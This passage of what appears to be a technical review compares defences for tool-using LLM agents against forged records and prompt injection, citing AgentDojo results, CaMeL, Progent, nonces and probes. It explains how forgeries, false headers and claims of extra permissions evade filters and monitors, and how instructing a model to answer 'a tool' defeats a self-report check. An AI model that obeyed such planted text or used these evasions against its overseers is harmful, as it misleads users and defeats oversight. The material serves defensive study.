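People who favour signing can accept all these results. Chen and colleagues still recommend signing lists of requirements, as long as something checks the list first. The strongest argument for signing is that far fewer people can forge a signed message. Anyone who can open a website can forge a browser's crash report, but to forge a server's signed report, an attacker has to steal the server's key, break into the server or get text into something it signs. In the formula above, a small $q$ is valuable even if it isn't zero.

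The TanStack case supports both this argument and the objection to it. An outsider can publish an impostor package with a similar name but, according to SLSA, cannot forge an attestation from a repository they don't control. TanStack's attackers had to work far harder than someone copying a DSN from a web page. They had to find a flaw in how the project handled pull requests, poison a shared cache and steal a token from a running machine.

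Signatures can also show investigators where to look after an attack. The TanStack attestations pointed them to one release process. SLSA notes that both runs that published malicious packages had failed, so an alert for packages from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. Researchers noticed the packages within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026), but it is unclear how much the attestations helped.

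Tracing works best when each signer has its own key. Chen and colleagues ran their experiments with one shared key, so a signature could not show which agent had made it. They later re-signed the stored lists with a separate key for each coordinating agent and repeated the checks. Every verdict was the same, and the corrupted lists passed again. Separate keys would therefore let the company identify the signer without losing any protection.

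A signature identifies the signer, who may not be the forger. If Sentry signed the forged event, the signature would identify Sentry, and an investigator would need Sentry's connection records to look for the stranger who sent it. Similarly, if a server signed a report that quoted a visitor, the investigator would need the server's request logs to look for that visitor.

A company can also withdraw an abused key, and the replacement stays private, unlike a new DSN. But withdrawing a key only prevents further forgeries. The TanStack malware ran as soon as someone installed a package, and it collected cloud credentials and login keys that a thief could keep using until their owners replaced them.

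## How the defences compare on forged data, and what they cost

When an outsider's text gets into a record before anyone signs it, the agent depends on defences applied after the text arrives. Choi and colleagues compared seven kinds of these defences, using the same agent and the same forgeries. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer model.

The agent ran on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, the simulated office. It had 96 ordinary tasks and faced the 108 data forgeries and 935 instruction injections.

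| Defence | Forgeries that succeeded | Share of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 53 | 49.1% |
| Input filter | 54 | 50.0% |
| Output check | 49 | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute | 44 | 40.7% |
| Nonces in field names | 31 | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 27 | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal mode | 25 | 23.1% |
| Progent | 24 | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 0 | 0% |

Instruction injections succeeded between 0 and 0.7 percent of the time in every row, and the rate with no added defence was 0.2 percent. A company that tested only those attacks would have no reason to choose one of these defences over another, or to add one at all.

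The four results between 22 and 29 percent are too close to rank, because they differ by at most seven forgeries. The true success rate behind the zero could also be above zero. If it were 2.7 percent, the chance of seeing no successes in 108 attempts would still be $(1-0.027)^{108}$, or about 5 percent.

### Why the forgeries got through

The input filter was Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that scans text for signs of injection. It flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the forgeries, which contain no phrases like "ignore previous instructions". *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested the same filter on pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause and contained no typical attack wording. The filter scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

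The output check was a second model that compared the agent's actions with the user's request. Actions based on forged data still match the request, and the check approved 94 of the 108. It sent the other 14 to a person, but only one of those warnings cited the forged data. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, which would have led a reviewer to investigate the wrong problem.

With plan-then-execute, a forged name or number goes into a step that was already planned. The small improvement may come from how the system divides the work. Choi and colleagues suspect that an executor is more sensitive to the layout of results when it only runs planned calls and reports what they return.

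Nonces did much worse here than on single questions about JSON records, where they cut the forgeries' success rate to between 0 and 3 percent. The forgeries that still succeeded added an item to a list. For example, if the user asked for the total of all transactions, the agent included a fake transaction even though its field names had the wrong nonce. Nonces worked when the agent had to read one particular field. For totals and counts, a developer could have ordinary code parse the records and do the arithmetic.

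Progent stopped a forgery when its policy restricted the argument that the forgery changed. The policy can restrict the recipient to someone the user has named, but it can't do this when the agent has to look the recipient up.

When CaMeL ran without policies, nothing stopped the values that its quarantined model misread. Normal mode's label checks should have caught many of them, but a bug kept the code from copying a tool result's label onto the values the quarantined model extracted from it, so forged data passed the checks as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1 percent figure is therefore little evidence about the design, and a corrected normal mode might do far better.

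Strict mode also tracks implicit flows, in which outside data affects a value without being copied into it. Here is an example in outline:

```
target = "/tmp"
if the log mentions a full disk:
    target = "/archive"
```

The planner wrote both paths, so neither contains an attacker's text, but an attacker who can write to the log can control which one runs. Strict mode treats that choice as untrusted. This stopped every forgery but also blocked much legitimate work, because what a useful program does next often depends on what it reads. The agent completed 36.5 percent of its ordinary tasks in strict mode, compared with 86.5 percent with no defence.

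Some of the protection may come from that failure to finish. If strict mode had only made the agent fail more often, with no effect on forgeries otherwise, the success rate might have fallen to roughly

$$49.1\% \times \frac{36.5}{86.5} \approx 21\%$$

The labels presumably account for the rest of the drop, but they can be wrong. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that *The LLMbda Calculus* found CaMeL can miss a dependency when the program skips a branch. In the example above, if the log doesn't mention a full disk, "/tmp" may keep its trusted label even though that choice also depended on the log.

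### What the rates would mean for one company

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 reports, of which 20 are forged. The figures below are illustrative, because the number of forgeries is invented and the AgentDojo rates were measured on a different kind of work.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed in the test | Genuine reports handled, of 9,980 | Forgeries that succeed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 86.5% | 8,633 | 9.8 |
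| Nonces | 83.3% | 8,313 | 5.7 |
| Progent | 81.4% | 8,124 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL, strict mode | 36.5% | 3,643 | 0 |

If the 20 attackers had used AgentDojo's instruction injections instead, the undefended agent would have obeyed 0.04 of them on average.

Whether a stronger defence is worth having depends on the harm $H$ from one successful forgery and the cost $c$ of a genuine report that the agent leaves for a person. A company gains by switching if

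$$\frac{H}{c} > \frac{\text{extra genuine reports left undone}}{\text{extra forgeries stopped}}$$

Adding nonces leaves 319 more reports undone than having no defence and stops about four forgeries, which is 78 undone reports per forgery stopped. For Progent the figure is 95. Switching from Progent to strict CaMeL leaves another 4,481 reports undone to stop the last 4.4 forgeries, or about 1,000 per forgery. If each undone report takes $20 of someone's time, that switch saves money only when a successful forgery costs more than about $20,000. Stolen cloud credentials could easily cost that much, but a misrouted support ticket would not.

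With 200 forgeries instead of 20, the last ratio falls to about 100, and strict mode pays for itself at $2,000 per forgery. There is so little evidence on how often criminals try this that a company has to guess the number of forgeries, which is the most important number in the calculation.

### How far to trust the comparison

All the results in the table might change with a model other than GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. On a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted text hijacked GPT-5.2 in 66.2 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9.5 percent.

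That result also casts doubt on the near-zero rate for instruction injections, which is probably low partly because AgentDojo's attacks have become familiar. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted text in ten AgentDojo tasks and ran each four times. The benchmark's own attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 luna. An ordinary-sounding instruction from someone other than the user worked on both models in 24 of 40 runs. The gap between forgeries and well-written instructions is therefore likely to be much smaller than 49.1 versus 0.2 percent.

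The tools were also simulated, but the basic trick works outside the simulation. Choi and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Claude emails that contained a fake second email, and both named the wrong sender. A bigger worry is that office requests often spell out what to do. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With no defence, instruction injections against GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3 percent of the time when the user specified everything and 87.5 percent when the outside text determined the action. A request to fix whatever an error report describes belongs in the second group.

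Choi and colleagues also tested every defence with the same forgeries, without adapting them, which can make a defence look much stronger than it is. For example, an input filter called PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but after Ma and colleagues had another model revise the attacks, 28 percent succeeded.

The comparison did not include a signing scheme. If a service had signed each tool result, its signature would also have covered the forged content, so signing alone would presumably have left the rate at 49.1 percent.

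### False claims instead of forged records

The study closest to a repeat is *Beyond Instruction Override*, by Zhang, Bertran and colleagues at Amazon (2026), which tested seven defences on five models, including GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer wants $1,074.99 and can plant text in the evidence. In one version the buyer plants a command to refund the larger amount, and in another a false statement that the larger amount is the authorised total.

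The buyer doesn't imitate the order record's format, so by Choi and colleagues' definition this is closer to a lie than a forgery. But it challenges the defences in the same way, because the agent keeps doing the user's task with a wrong value. The table gives averages over the five models for six of the defences.

| Defence | Commands that succeeded | False facts that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
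|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text (spotlighting) | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| A model that removes injections (DRIFT's isolator) | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
| Requiring evidence for each action (ARGUS) | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| Progent | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL with labels on fields | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

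In a closer analysis of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT's isolator completely removed 78 to 85 percent of the commands, but only 26 to 34 percent of the false facts and of the claims that misinterpreted a real figure. The false facts and misinterpretations that got past it misled the agents about as often as they did with no defence. The input filter has the same problem to a greater degree.

Progent did far worse than in Choi and colleagues' test, blocking only 6 to 8 percent of the harmful calls that the two agents attempted. Nearly all of those calls used a tool the task needed, and the right amount was unknown until the agent read the records. Progent's usefulness to a company therefore depends on how many of its agent's important arguments are known from the request, which for a repair agent is probably few.

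CaMeL again had the lowest attack success rate, but it completed so few tasks that failure to finish could account for most of its apparent protection in this test. Across all the attacks, including some that combined several arguments, 17.0 percent succeeded when there was no defence. Scaling that down by the drop in completed tasks gives 2.4 percent, not far above the 1.3 percent that succeeded against CaMeL.

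Repeating the user's request cut the success of forged commands by more than half without reducing the number of ordinary tasks completed. Each request stated which record should settle the matter, so repeating it probably directed the model to that record. It helped much less against false facts.

### Later defences aimed at forged records

Several newer defences check claims in the text against a record of what the agent's software did. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), the attacker plants false notes of a completed safety step in the agent's memory, and the defence checks whether the step really ran. None of the forged notes succeeded, including in 300 trials per model with reworded forgeries. A filter that looked for suspicious phrases gave no benefit once an attacking model had learned which phrases to avoid. The same kind of check against the record should expose the fake tool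 call in the pull request attack.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that at first treated a payee as known if the name had appeared earlier in a sender or recipient field, which a planted message could supply. The improved version accepts a name only from a trusted tool's answer to a lookup that the agent itself made. This stopped the tested evasion without increasing false alarms or missed attacks. The forged maintainer's comment would be harder to catch this way because it arrives inside a genuine answer to the agent's own lookup. To catch it, the monitor would also need to read the author field by fixed rules.

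Other researchers leave the decision to the model but give it better evidence. In *SudoBench* (2026), the agent's software writes a header above each document giving its source and whether anyone has authenticated it. The attacker puts a false header in the document, or a line claiming that the session has extra permissions. The models followed the forgery in 25 of 300 runs, and six of the ten, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. Each model had only 15 runs for each kind of forgery, so never following one kind is consistent with a true rate as high as 18 percent.

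*The Envelope Layer* reported more mixed results with forged source labels. Replacing a weak genuine label with a strong one reduced the attack success rate from 86 to 23 percent on the agent program OpenClaw and from 71 to 52 percent on another, Hermes. It made no measurable difference on Claude. When the model has to interpret a label, the benefit seems to depend heavily on the program around the model, which is a good reason to have code enforce the label.

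Edelman and colleagues propose detecting role confusion inside the model. The software always has a record of which text came from a tool, so they train a linear probe to read which role the model assigns to each token, and raise an alarm when that role doesn't match the record. They first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This worked until the attacker added an instruction to answer "a tool", after which Gemma 4 31B's answers identified almost none of the forgeries. The probe still caught those, and it separated forged user messages from clean text almost perfectly.

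The probe needs access to the model's activations, which companies using a closed model don't have. It also can't detect attacks that don't impersonate another role. A model may treat the forged comment as a maintainer's while still correctly classifying it as tool output, which leaves no disagreement for the probe to detect.

### Whether label tracking is getting cheaper

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the model must plan before it sees any data, though better models should plan better. Peters-Gill and colleagues isolated this effect by running CaMeL without policies. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, each protected separately, and counted how many ordinary tasks were completed.

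| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL, no policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% |

The row for Claude Fable 5 excludes the tasks it refused, which were more than half of the total. The trend is encouraging but uneven. On a second benchmark, about maintaining industrial equipment, GPT-5.5 lost only about 5 points, while Claude Fable 5 lost 21. Most failures occurred in tasks such as debugging, where the agent had to read a result before it could know that it needed another step.

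Some attacks also succeeded when each agent was protected separately. One agent could treat a web page as untrusted and then paste its text into a message to a second agent, which read the message as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by making agents pass outside text separately from instructions, with its labels attached. All the remaining attacks then failed, but GPT-5.5's task completion fell further, to 66.0 percent. That figure doesn't include any further loss from the policies that strict mode enforces.

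Labels that are too coarse can also reject many legitimate tasks and still miss forgeries. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed fixed tool calls through several kinds of check. In one set, a CaMeL-style check blocked all 20 attacks but also rejected 5 of 20 legitimate tasks. In another set, where a trusted document contained a block of outside text, checks that relied only on the document's origin let through all 40 attacks.

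Tracking also adds delay. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the delay as substantial for methods that hide data in variables or run the model more than once. It calls for lighter tracking and principled rules on when code may safely relax a label.

One way to relax a label is to ask the user. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) tested this on agents that store facts from outside sources in memory and use them later. Code prevented the agent from relying on such a fact until the user had confirmed it. This blocked every simple planted fact. When there was no attack, the agent had to consult the user on 14 percent of requests, with each of the six models tested. The code also kept trusted and untrusted memories apart. Without that separation, the user's answers lost their trusted status, and the more careful models had to consult the user more often, by another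 10 to 15 percentage points.

At 14 percent, the company with 10,000 reports would get 1,400 questions, far fewer than the 4,990 extra reports that strict CaMeL would leave undone. But that study used a simulated user, and a real developer may answer less carefully.
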